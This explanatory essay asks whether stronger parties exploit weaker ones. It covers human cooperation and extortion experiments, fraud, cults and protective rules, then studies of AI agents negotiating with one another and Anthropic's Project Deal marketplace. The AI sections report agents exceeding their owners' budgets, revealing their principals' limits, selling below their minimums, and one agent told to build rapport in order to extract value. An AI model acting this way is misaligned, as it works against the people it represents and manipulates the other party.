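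The results differ when both players can gain. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) studied 792 students, many of whom played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid each player 48 units and mutual defection paid each 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, the match had a 75% chance of continuing. The researchers placed students with high and low Raven test scores in separate sessions without telling them why. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation then rose to 80–90% among the high scorers and stayed near 40% among the low scorers.

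Much of the difference came from lower scorers who broke off a run of mutual cooperation to gain two extra units. The high scorers also mostly failed to cooperate when the chance of another round fell to 50%, so they weren't simply nicer people.

In sessions that mixed the two groups, cooperation rose among both. Higher scorers earned more during the sessions, but payoffs converged by the end, which Proto and colleagues took as a sign that the more intelligent players were not extracting surplus from the others. However, the game gave them little reason to try. Defecting against a steady cooperator earns 50 units instead of 48, so even a selfish player does well to keep cooperating. The result might have been different in a game where defecting brought a larger gain.

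In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, the same three economists (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) directly compared sessions separated by score with mixed sessions, using 214 students in Heidelberg. Lower scorers were better off in mixed sessions, and higher scorers were somewhat worse off. Over the first 20 matches, people in the low-scoring sessions cooperated about 22% less often than people in the mixed sessions, and those in the high-scoring sessions about 10% more often. The higher scorers' loss from mixing then faded, while the lower scorers' gain lasted. The weaker players benefited from the gap in ability because they learned to cooperate faster. However, after a partner's one-sided defection, higher scorers were less likely to cooperate again in mixed sessions than among themselves. The researchers attribute this to errors, since forgiving strategies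 earn less when many players lose track of their own plans.

The students in these dilemma games generally did not know their partners' scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 430 students and showed some of them their own score next to their partner's approximate score. In the prisoner's dilemma, this made the higher scorer about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round. The lower scorer lost about 2.3 units in that round, and the higher scorer gained nothing measurable.

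Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game in which two players earn something only if they settle on the same outcome. One outcome pays them 48 and 25, and the other reverses the amounts, so the fair solution is to take turns. Higher scorers who knew their rank insisted on their favourite outcome more often. More attempts to coordinate failed, so they didn't get that outcome more often, but their partners got their own favourite less often. When the smaller payoff was 12 rather than 25, the higher scorers conceded instead. Knowing about a gap can apparently hurt the weaker party even if the stronger one has no skill at exploiting it.

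All these players were university students, and the gaps between them were modest. In Arizona, the top half scored an average of 7 points higher than the bottom half on a 60-question test. A gap of that size brought a fifth more money, but this is weak evidence of what a far larger gap would bring.

### Resisting extortion

Press and Dyson's extortioner, which takes a fixed multiple of its opponent's gains in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, does well only if the opponent gives in to improve its own score, and people often refuse. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what they were facing. Some programs were extortionate and others were generous, meaning they were designed to encourage cooperation but not to come out ahead.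 Against either kind, a student could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round.

The students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs and 34.2% with the extortioners. The extortioners still earned more than the people they played against, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous program. Refusing was costly punishment, because cooperating 10% less with the stronger extortioner cost the person about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

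The students did not need to understand the program to resist it. They cooperated 81% of the time if the other side had just cooperated and 22% of the time if it had not, which requires remembering only one round and no analysis. More than half said afterwards that they had cared about equality. A less intelligent player can reciprocate in this way as well as a clever one, and doing so made extortion a poor way to earn money.

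The defence weakened when people knew that their opponent was a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran strong versions of the extortionate and generous programs against 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. Students who knew, and who played 500 rounds, cooperated with the extortionate program 68% of the time. It averaged 2.94 points a round, 30% more than the generous program's 2.26. Extortion did not beat generosity when the game lasted only 60 rounds or when students didn't know their opponent was a computer. People apparently adapt to a machine's unfairness, which they would punish in another person, if they have time to work out which choices score best.

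Human players also use extortion themselves, and D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that they can earn more from it than from mutual cooperation. A stronger position encourages extortion. In the experiment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one randomly chosen member of each group could replace another member after every ten rounds. Almost half of the people with this power became extortioners, and they made a substantial net gain. Because the power was assigned at random, superior intelligence can't explain the result. A bonus for the player who finished ahead had a similar effect in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), leading extortioners to hold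 out against punishment until their partners gave in.

### Bargains too complicated to exploit

To exploit a weak partner, a negotiator first has to work out who is weak, and the partner has to recognize it too. Agranov, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) with 195 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 72 at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Three players divided a prize by majority vote. One player proposed a division, and if it failed, a new round began with a new proposal, up to a limit of one, two or three rounds.

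In the three-round game, nobody gets anything if every proposal fails, so whoever proposes last can keep the whole prize. Suppose the players always learn one round ahead who will propose next. In the second round, someone knows she won't make the last proposal, so she expects nothing if the game goes on. The second proposer can therefore win her vote without offering her anything, and keep the whole prize. The same argument applies in the first round, so in theory the first proposer gets everything.

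The students fell far short of this. In accepted first proposals, the first proposer kept about half the prize at Caltech and between 41% and 44% at Irvine. But students were willing to exploit weakness they could see. In the one-round game, the weak partner was easy to spot because she would get 5% if the vote failed, while the other would get 90%. There, 86% of Caltech proposals offered a share to just one partner, always the weak one, and the proposer asked for an average of 77%.

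Equal splits rose from 13% of agreements in the one-round game to 81% in the three-round game at Irvine, and from 22% to 52% at Caltech. At Irvine, about half of the equal splits divided the prize between two players and left the third with nothing.

How people voted explains much of the change. Players who didn't realise that their position was weak voted down low offers, and Agranov and colleagues found that, given this voting, an equal offer to a single weak partner was close to the best a proposer could do. Not knowing they were weak gave these players a kind of bargaining power, much as a rigid automaton can force a perfect reasoner to be generous. Greater skill reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Caltech students, who have higher average mathematics scores, were better at identifying weak partners and offered equal splits less often. But they bargained only with one another, so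 the experiment doesn't show how much they would have taken from students at Irvine.

### Whether fraudsters outwit their victims

In conversation, people can also exploit each other by making up stories, which these games don't allow because players can only choose a number or a move. Fraud is common enough to show that trusting strangers is riskier than it feels. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints for 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, a third more than the year before. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted over $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses for the same year. The two totals overlap and many victims never report, so their sum is not the true figure.

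Low cognitive ability seems to make people more vulnerable, especially in old age. Boyle and colleagues (2019), in *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, followed 935 older people without dementia for about six years. Those who were less wary of scams at the start were more likely to develop dementia, which suggests wariness declines early in the disease. But the study measured attitudes to scams rather than losses from them.

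Lei Yu and colleagues (2023) came closer to real fraud in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. They contacted 644 older people (average age about 85) while posing as an invented government agency. About two thirds did not engage, 15% engaged but voiced doubts, and 16% engaged without showing any. Those who voiced doubts had the highest scores for cognition and financial literacy. Those who engaged without doubts knew notably little about scams. Intelligence evidently didn't stop people from engaging, though it may have helped them question what they heard.

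Among younger and healthier people the link is less clear. In the FTC's figures, people in their twenties who report a fraud are more likely to have lost money than people in their seventies who do, although the older victims typically lose more. A 2006 study for the investor education foundation of NASD, then the American brokers' regulator, found that victims of investment fraud knew more about finance than non-victims did. This is probably because swindlers look for people with savings and an interest in investing, but it does show that financial knowledge offers little protection.

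Fraudsters also don't need to be cleverer than the people they cheat. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?*, Cormac Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that fraudsters benefit from telling an implausible story. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but following up each reply takes hours, so the story helps by putting off everyone who would see through the scheme later. A sender of average intelligence can therefore find unusually gullible people without being able to deceive anyone else.

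Much online fraud is also routine work done on a large scale. In 2023 the UN Human Rights Office reported credible estimates that criminal gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Many of these workers were well educated, but they had not become scammers because of any special talent for it. The gangs supplied the targets and the methods. A worker who has told the same story to hundreds of people has heard most of the objections that a victim hearing it for the first time might raise.

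In *Truth-Default Theory*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) argues that even clever people are open to deception because people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. This usually serves them well, he argues, because most statements are honest. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults about the lies they had told the previous day. About 60% said they had told none, and roughly 5% accounted for about half of the lies. Fraudsters exploit this trust, but anyone who treated every stranger as a frequent liar would lose far more in missed friendships and trade than they saved.

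Trying harder to spot lies wouldn't help much. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges and found that they distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A later analysis by the same researchers found that accuracy varied between judges hardly more than it would by chance. So there is little sign that intelligent people are better at reading liars. But most of these experiments kept judges from checking anything, and Levine argues that people usually catch lies afterwards, through evidence, other people's reports or a confession. A more intelligent target may well be better at checking, if something prompts them to check.

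### Who joins a cult

Few people who attended recruitment workshops run by the Unification Church, the movement that Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea, went on to join, which suggests that cult recruitment doesn't work by overpowering weaker minds. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended the movement's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% had nothing more to do with it. Some 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar result in California, where about 9% of 104 workshop guests joined.

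Those who did join were typically young, middle class and reasonably well educated. Barker compared them with people who attended and left, and with others of similar background who had never attended. The people who seemed most easily led, such as those with a history of psychological trouble, tended not to join or soon dropped out. Joiners more often had religious or idealistic hopes that the movement seemed to answer. But people had chosen to come to the workshops, so the figures don't show how the average stranger would have reacted.

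Low conversion rates are also compatible with great power over the few who stay. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, described how such power works in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), based on interviews with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had been through political "thought reform" in China. He listed eight features:

- control over information and contact with others;
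- staged experiences that seem spontaneous;
- a demand for purity;
- compulsory confession;
- a doctrine beyond question;
- stock phrases that cut off thought;
- the doctrine's authority over personal experience;
- the group's claim to decide who deserves to exist.

None of these requires the leader to be more intelligent than the followers. Most depend on controlling people's surroundings for a long time, and Lifton's subjects included highly educated people.

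Members of some notorious groups had more schooling than most of the population. In a survey of Rajneeshpuram, the commune that followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh built in Oregon in the 1980s, about two thirds of respondents had a college degree. The senior members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, included a heart surgeon and several science graduates. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had failed to get into university. Schooling is an imperfect measure of intelligence, and no study appears to have given leaders and followers the same test. But some of Asahara's followers could make a nerve agent, so he could not have led them by being better at chemistry.

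The leader often has little direct part in recruitment. Moon hardly met the young people who came to the London workshops. Ordinary members, who were much like the recruits, invited them, befriended them and answered their questions. The members' advantages over a newcomer were their conviction and their numbers, which let them surround a guest for a weekend with people who all agreed.

### What keeps weaker people safe

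Children and their parents are a better test of the matched-ability explanation than two adult strangers. Almost any adult could outwit a five-year-old, yet most children are safe with most adults. Affection accounts for much of this, and other adults also watch over children. In many countries the law lets minors cancel most of the contracts they make. People with dementia have similar protections but often less company, and relatives and carers are among the people who most often steal from them. Wide gaps in ability are therefore normal in human life, and whether the more able person exploits the less able one depends heavily on who else is around.

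Protection between adult strangers also comes largely from outside the conversation, through rules that help customers without making them any more capable. Under an FTC rule, Americans have three days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers, so buyers can reconsider after the seller leaves. American brokers may delay a suspicious withdrawal from an older customer's account. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to look for fraud that the customer missed.

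Reputation similarly lets a buyer use what earlier buyers learned. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see his record. The record is valuable to the seller only while he keeps it clean, and a buyer can read it without knowing how to judge postcards or people. Reputation gives little protection against someone who can change names after each fraud.

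Leaving or asking a friend is simpler still. The students who faced an extortionate program could only refuse to cooperate, but a person in a public forum can walk away or show the offer to someone else. In a 2019 survey of people who had reported scams, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation and its partners found that those who lost money were more likely to have had nobody to discuss the offer with. Fraudsters often tell victims to keep a transaction secret, and Lifton put control over contact with others first on his list. Both suggest that contact with other people is a serious obstacle to manipulation.

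Matched ability still matters, but more across a society than between the two people talking. Courts and regulators can restrain a swindler only if someone on their staff, or someone who alerts them, can understand the scheme. The financier Bernard Madoff deceived banks, charities and wealthy investors for decades, and by the end his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at another firm, worked out that the returns were impossible and began warning the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000. The commission failed to stop the fraud, which lasted until investors asked for their money back in 2008.

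## Bargaining experiments between stronger and weaker models

Researchers can pair AI models that differ far more in ability than the students in human bargaining studies do. They can also repeat a negotiation hundreds of times, swap the models' roles, and see the limits each side keeps secret from the other.

### Enlarging the surplus and dividing it

In the usual design, one model buys and another sells. The buyer's prompt states the most it may pay, b, and the seller's prompt states the least it may accept, s. Neither model sees the other's limit. They exchange messages and offers for a limited number of rounds, and either can accept the latest offer or leave without a deal. If they agree on a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s, which add up to a surplus of b − s. Most studies have each model play both roles, since one role often has an advantage.

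Researchers measure the size of the surplus separately from its division. Efficiency is the surplus a pair achieves as a percentage of the maximum possible. A side's surplus share is the percentage of the achieved surplus it receives. If the agents negotiate only over price, the surplus is fixed, and they can lose it only by failing to agree. If they also negotiate over extras, delivery dates or several goods at once, a clever agent can enlarge the surplus by finding a combination that suits both sides better.

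A stronger agent can enlarge the surplus and still leave the weaker side worse off. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $6,000 for a van, and a buyer will pay up to $7,000. The seller also has roof racks worth $100 to the seller and $500 to the buyer. Two weak agents haggle over the van alone and agree on $6,500, so each side gains $500. A stronger selling agent asks what the buyer needs the van for, then offers the van and racks together for $7,100. The package is worth $7,500 to the buyer and $6,100 to the seller, so the buyer gains $400 and the seller gains $1,000. The surplus has grown from $1,000 to $1,400, but the buyer gains $100 less than it did with the weak seller.

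If the strong seller had asked for $6,900, the buyer would have gained $600, which is less than half of the larger surplus but more than the buyer got from the weak seller. So a stronger opponent can take more than half of the surplus without making the weaker side worse off. In this example, that happens at prices above $6,800 and up to $7,000, beyond which the buyer does worse than with the weak seller.

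### Haggling over consumer goods

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, ran one of the first experiments to measure the financial effect of a capability gap. They collected 100 real products, including electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and had nine models negotiate over a random sample of 50. Both agents knew the list price, and the seller also knew the wholesale cost, as estimated by GPT-4o. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The agents negotiated only over price, so any gain for one was a loss for the other.

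The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared seven pairings on 39 negotiations that all seven had completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from list price | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
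| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers. Their profits also fell by a larger percentage than their prices. If a seller's costs are 80% of the usual price, a 14% price cut removes 70% of its profit. However, the average price was about $1.4 million, so the price comparison mostly reflects home sales.

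The baseline is a pair of strong agents, so the 2% is what a buyer loses by using a weak agent against a strong seller. It doesn't show how the same buyer would have done against a weak seller. In another of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, the best and worst buyers got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart when GPT-3.5 was selling, but GPT-3.5's own discount as a buyer varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller. A weak buyer's result therefore depended much more on its opponent than on its own weakness.

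The same researchers tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against one another and against DeepSeek-R1. The larger models got better prices in both roles. This is better evidence that ability matters than a comparison of different companies' models, because one developer trained all six in a similar way.

Some agents lost their principals' money largely through their own mistakes, with little skill needed from the opponent. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 3% or less for the newer OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500. Other buying agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. Buying agents with large budgets also tended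 to accept the first price they could afford. Some weak buying agents with small budgets instead kept haggling until the 30-round limit, long after the seller had named its lowest price.

Later models make fewer such blunders, but they still differ greatly in the deals they get. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five leading models of 2025 carry out 15,000 negotiations over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings. In 400 of them a deal could benefit both sides, and in the other 200 the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. Agents made binding offers through a separate tool, so it was clear which prices were real offers.

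In the 400 listings where both could gain, every model broke its own limit less than 1% of the time. When they agreed, they divided the surplus very unequally:

| Model | Average surplus share as buyer | Average surplus share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

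OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price when selling, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price fast enough to close over 95% of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It kept 11.6% of the surplus when buying from o3, while o3 kept 32.3% when buying from a copy of itself. Despite its concessions, Flash closed a smaller proportion of possible deals than any other buyer.

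The other 200 listings showed exploitation more clearly. The seller should have walked away from all of them, but when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum price 11.5% of the time and Flash 9.5%. GPT-4.1's average across all five buyers was only 2.3%, so practically all of its losing sales were to o3. DeepSeek-V3 rarely sold at a loss, even though it got the smallest share of any seller in the profitable deals.

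### More surplus and more extraction

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of capability gaps in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, with more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. They varied the agents' capability, their number (up to ten), and how strongly their interests conflicted.

They measured capability by ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess, and a 100-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time. The ratings are independent of the negotiations, so a model doesn't count as strong just because it bargains well. But they may partly reflect an agreeable manner, which could also help in a negotiation.

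The agents played three games. In item allocation, they divided goods among themselves. In treaty bargaining, they settled the terms of a common agreement. In participatory budgeting, they decided which shared projects to fund.

Researchers need a standard of fair division to tell exploitation from ordinary success. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis that studies the same kinds of games, uses the Nash bargaining solution for item allocation and treaties. This solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose agent A values a painting at 60, a lamp at 30 and a rug at 10, while agent B values them at 20, 30 and 50. If A takes the painting and B takes the lamp and the rug, A gains 60 and B gains 80, and the product is 4,800. No other allocation has a higher product. If A gets the lamp too, the gains are 90 and 50, and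 the product falls to 4,500. The total is 140 either way, so a researcher who measured only efficiency would not see that A took 30 points from B.

For participatory budgeting, the thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each party contributes in proportion to its benefit. If a project costs 90 and is worth 100 to one agent and 50 to the other, the first should pay 60 and the second 30. If the first agent is stronger and talks the second into paying half, for example, it exploits the second by this standard.

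Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents left less surplus unclaimed and also took more from weaker agents. The change from fair to exploitative play already occurs within the range of current frontier models. Developers have since released stronger models, which would take still more if the trend continued.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, which is a change that helps someone and harms nobody. In the van example, a weak buyer would benefit from facing a stronger seller if the price were $6,900, but not if it were $7,100. The buyer gets less than half of the surplus at either price, which is unfair by the Nash standard, so unfairness by that standard isn't enough to show whether the buyer benefits from the stronger seller.

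The effect of a capability gap also depended on the game. Zhang and colleagues found that outcomes changed less as the gap widened in treaty bargaining than in the other two games, possibly because both parties have to live under the same treaty, whereas an item goes to only one agent. But the Princeton thesis reports that signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and diplomatic accords. The two results could both be right if strong agents get unfair treaty terms but gain little more as the gap widens. It would be rash to treat treaty-like deals as safe for the weaker side until a study separates the average level of exploitation from its growth with the gap.

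Competition had a less predictable effect. The thesis found that more competition lowered the agents' total gains. According to *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, greater capability no longer brought steady improvement when competition was high. This may be because a weak agent loses little by refusing a deal that offers it little. Von Neumann's minimax theorem suggests a similar limit on exploitation, since each player in a two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees a minimum expected payoff, but a weak model still has to find that strategy.

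Giving agents a larger budget of reasoning tokens, the text a model writes to itself before it answers, didn't reliably improve their results either, so thinking time alone doesn't explain capability gaps in bargaining. What a model thinks about may matter more. NegoMate, the agent that won a large negotiation competition at MIT, reasoned step by step before each negotiation about its role, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point. But its creator had also built classic negotiation theory into its instructions, so the extra reasoning may not explain the win.

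In the thesis's preliminary results with more than two agents, stronger agents often kept their advantage and sometimes increased it, by forming coalitions or by steering the group towards a focal point, an outcome that everyone expects the others to choose. These results are less encouraging than D'Andrea's finding that an optimizer facing two learners can lose the payoff it could be sure of against one, which suggests that a group of weak agents might restrain a strong one.

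### Why the more capable model does not always win

General capability seems to predict how much surplus a pair creates better than it predicts who gets it. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), flagship models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains, mid-tier models 96.4% and baseline models 91.0%. Capability accounted for about two thirds of the variation in efficiency that the experiment's design produced. How the pair split those gains depended more on which company made the model.

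Even the efficiency ranking changed when the researchers shrank the gains for each round of delay. Flagship models usually rejected the first offers and kept searching for better ones. Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average and achieved 98.7% of the possible gains without the delay penalty, but only 50.8% with it, less than every baseline model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, took only 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%. Settling quickly hurt Flash in Bergemann and colleagues' price negotiations, but it would be an advantage in a market where goods spoil.

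*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) found that GPT-4, the most powerful model in its tests, got disappointing results in negotiation despite following instructions well. Newer models bargain much better, but they haven't all improved in the same way. *The Illusion of Rationality* (late 2025) found that leading models develop distinct, persistent strategies instead of converging on rational play, and that some roles had a clear advantage. Because strategies differ, an agent that does badly against one strong model may do reasonably well against an equally strong model from another company.

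A strong model may also understand its opponent but fail to use that knowledge well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents could usually state what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to trade one concession for another over several turns. The result depended more on opening offers and a tendency to accommodate the other side. This fits o3's success with very high opening prices, a tactic that doesn't require deep insight into the buyer. Much of stronger models' current advantage in bargaining may come from simple habits that a weaker model could copy.

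Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. The training roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the small models obtained. For example, when the 8-billion-parameter model sold to GPT-4.1, its share rose from 32.5% to 60.6%. But the training also made the 14-billion-parameter model concede so little as a seller that it closed only 49% of possible deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97%.

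The researchers then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 as the opponent, and the models lost nearly all their earlier gains. The reward for surplus was zero whether a model walked away or accepted a losing deal, so the models learned to close deals on almost any terms. Two models with the same size and nearly the same general knowledge can thus divide the surplus very differently because they were trained to bargain differently. Researchers who compare models from different developers can easily mistake this for a difference in capability.

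Scaffolding, which is software that guides a model through the steps of a task, can also narrow the gap without any retraining. *PieArena* (2026), which tests models on business-school negotiation cases, found that it helped weaker models a lot and frontier models only modestly. Measuring only how often agents reach a deal would miss much of the gap. According to Feedbagel's summary of *TERMS-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark of 13 agents, frontier models almost always reach a deal but differ in how much surplus they extract, how well they estimate the other side's position and how well they follow their instructions.

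Instructions can matter as much as training. In the MIT competition, entrants from over 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that carried out more than 180,000 negotiations. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one entrant who told an agent to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much. Warmer agents generally did better.

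The comparison with o3 suggests that opening aggressively works only if the agent makes concessions afterwards. Warmth could also be a tactic. A successful agent called Therapist 2.0 was told to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" from the deal. A weaker agent that watches only for threats and insults would have no reason to distrust it.

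### When agents know each other's values

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models and found that making both sides reveal what a deal is worth to them can increase extraction, even though it is an obvious way to protect a weaker agent. Their main experiments paired copies of the same model, so neither agent could beat the other through greater ability.

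In the trading game, two agents exchanged units of two goods. Each knew its own values and either the other's ranking of the goods or the other's exact values. A ranking is enough to show which trades would benefit both sides. Exact values also show how much an agent can demand before the other would rather not trade. In one example, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew only the rankings swapped two units of one good for two of the other and achieved the largest possible surplus. When they knew the exact values, one agent gave one unit for two and gained more, but the pair achieved only 75% of the possible surplus.

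Exact values had opposite effects on different models:

| Model | Efficiency when agents knew rankings | Efficiency when agents knew exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly all the surplus from the rankings, so more detail could help them only in dividing it. Sonnet 5 and Luna missed good trades, and the detail helped them find some. For Sol, in markets where the second agent had more opportunity to extract surplus, exact values raised that agent's share of the possible surplus by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its partner's by 22.5. The pair's combined share therefore fell by about as much as the second agent's rose.

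Disclosing exact values doesn't always hurt the best models. When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of goods from two to ten, disclosure helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to the tenth, Sol. With so many possible exchanges, good ones were hard enough to find that the extra detail was useful.

In bargaining over a single price, the order of moves could produce as much inequality as one might expect from a large capability gap. When GPT-5.1 bargained with a copy of itself, with both knowing the exact values and only one offer and one reply allowed, the seller took 97.3% of the surplus if it moved first and 0.4% if it moved second. With six messages instead of two, the seller's shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. Some models divided the surplus almost equally when they had longer to talk, but Grok 4.7 still kept 98.7% when it sold and moved first. An agent that moved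 second could end up with less than its opponent even when it alone knew both values.

Full disclosure was most harmful in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Sellers who knew everyone's values asked for more, and most buyers offered less. As a result, many deals that would have benefited both sides fell through. For copies of Claude Opus 5.5, efficiency dropped from 94.6% to 64.1%.

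Erdogan and colleagues also tested pairs of different models and again found that full disclosure made auctions less efficient. But they scored each pair's joint result, so these tests don't show whether the stronger model would use the information to take more from the weaker one. Their most promising alternative was a mediator that knew both sides' exact values and proposed trades to maximise total gain. Both agents still had to accept, and they achieved nearly all the possible surplus. A weak agent could benefit from such a mediator without revealing its limits to a stronger opponent, but only if its principal can trust the mediator to divide the gains fairly.

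### What simulated deals leave out

Nobody loses real money in these experiments, and a model may bargain differently if it believes the negotiation is an exercise. The researchers also told the agents to seek the best outcome for themselves, and Bergemann and colleagues added advice on aggressive opening offers and slow concessions. The results therefore measure how well models can extract surplus when told to. They are less informative about how hard a model would press a weaker agent if its principal had only asked it to sell a bicycle.

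Small differences in the set-up can also change how a model appears to bargain. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, o3 got good prices as a seller but closed relatively few deals. With Bergemann and colleagues' prompt and tools, it got the best prices and closed the most deals as both buyer and seller. A ranking from one simulated market may not hold in a real market with different rules.

Most of these negotiations are also one-off. A seller that opens at three times its minimum price faces no penalty if buyers resent it, because it has no reputation or repeat customers to lose. Simulations tend to exaggerate exploitation for this reason, but they could also understate it, since a real agent might spend weeks gaining a weaker agent's trust before asking for anything. Experiments in which agents trade people's real belongings, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, make the stakes less artificial.

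The agents can usually leave, but they earn nothing if they do, because they have no other partner. Competition would limit what a strong agent could take. If a second seller offered the buyer in the van example a similar van for $6,500, the buyer would gain $500, and the stronger seller couldn't charge more than $7,000 for the van with racks. But competition protects the buyer only if its agent asks for a second quote and notices that the package at $7,100 is the worse offer.

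## A marketplace with real goods, and owners who did not notice

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Unlike simulated price negotiations, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real goods, which the owners had agreed to hand over at whatever price their agents settled on. Each agent also had dozens of possible partners, so it could turn down a bad offer and try another.

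### Four copies of one market

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write each agent's instructions. Every agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards Anthropic gave each owner a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

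The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software called on them in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and could not consult their owners.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, counted, and the employees did not learn which until they had filled in a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. So nobody lost money because of Haiku, but the owners did not know that when they gave their instructions.

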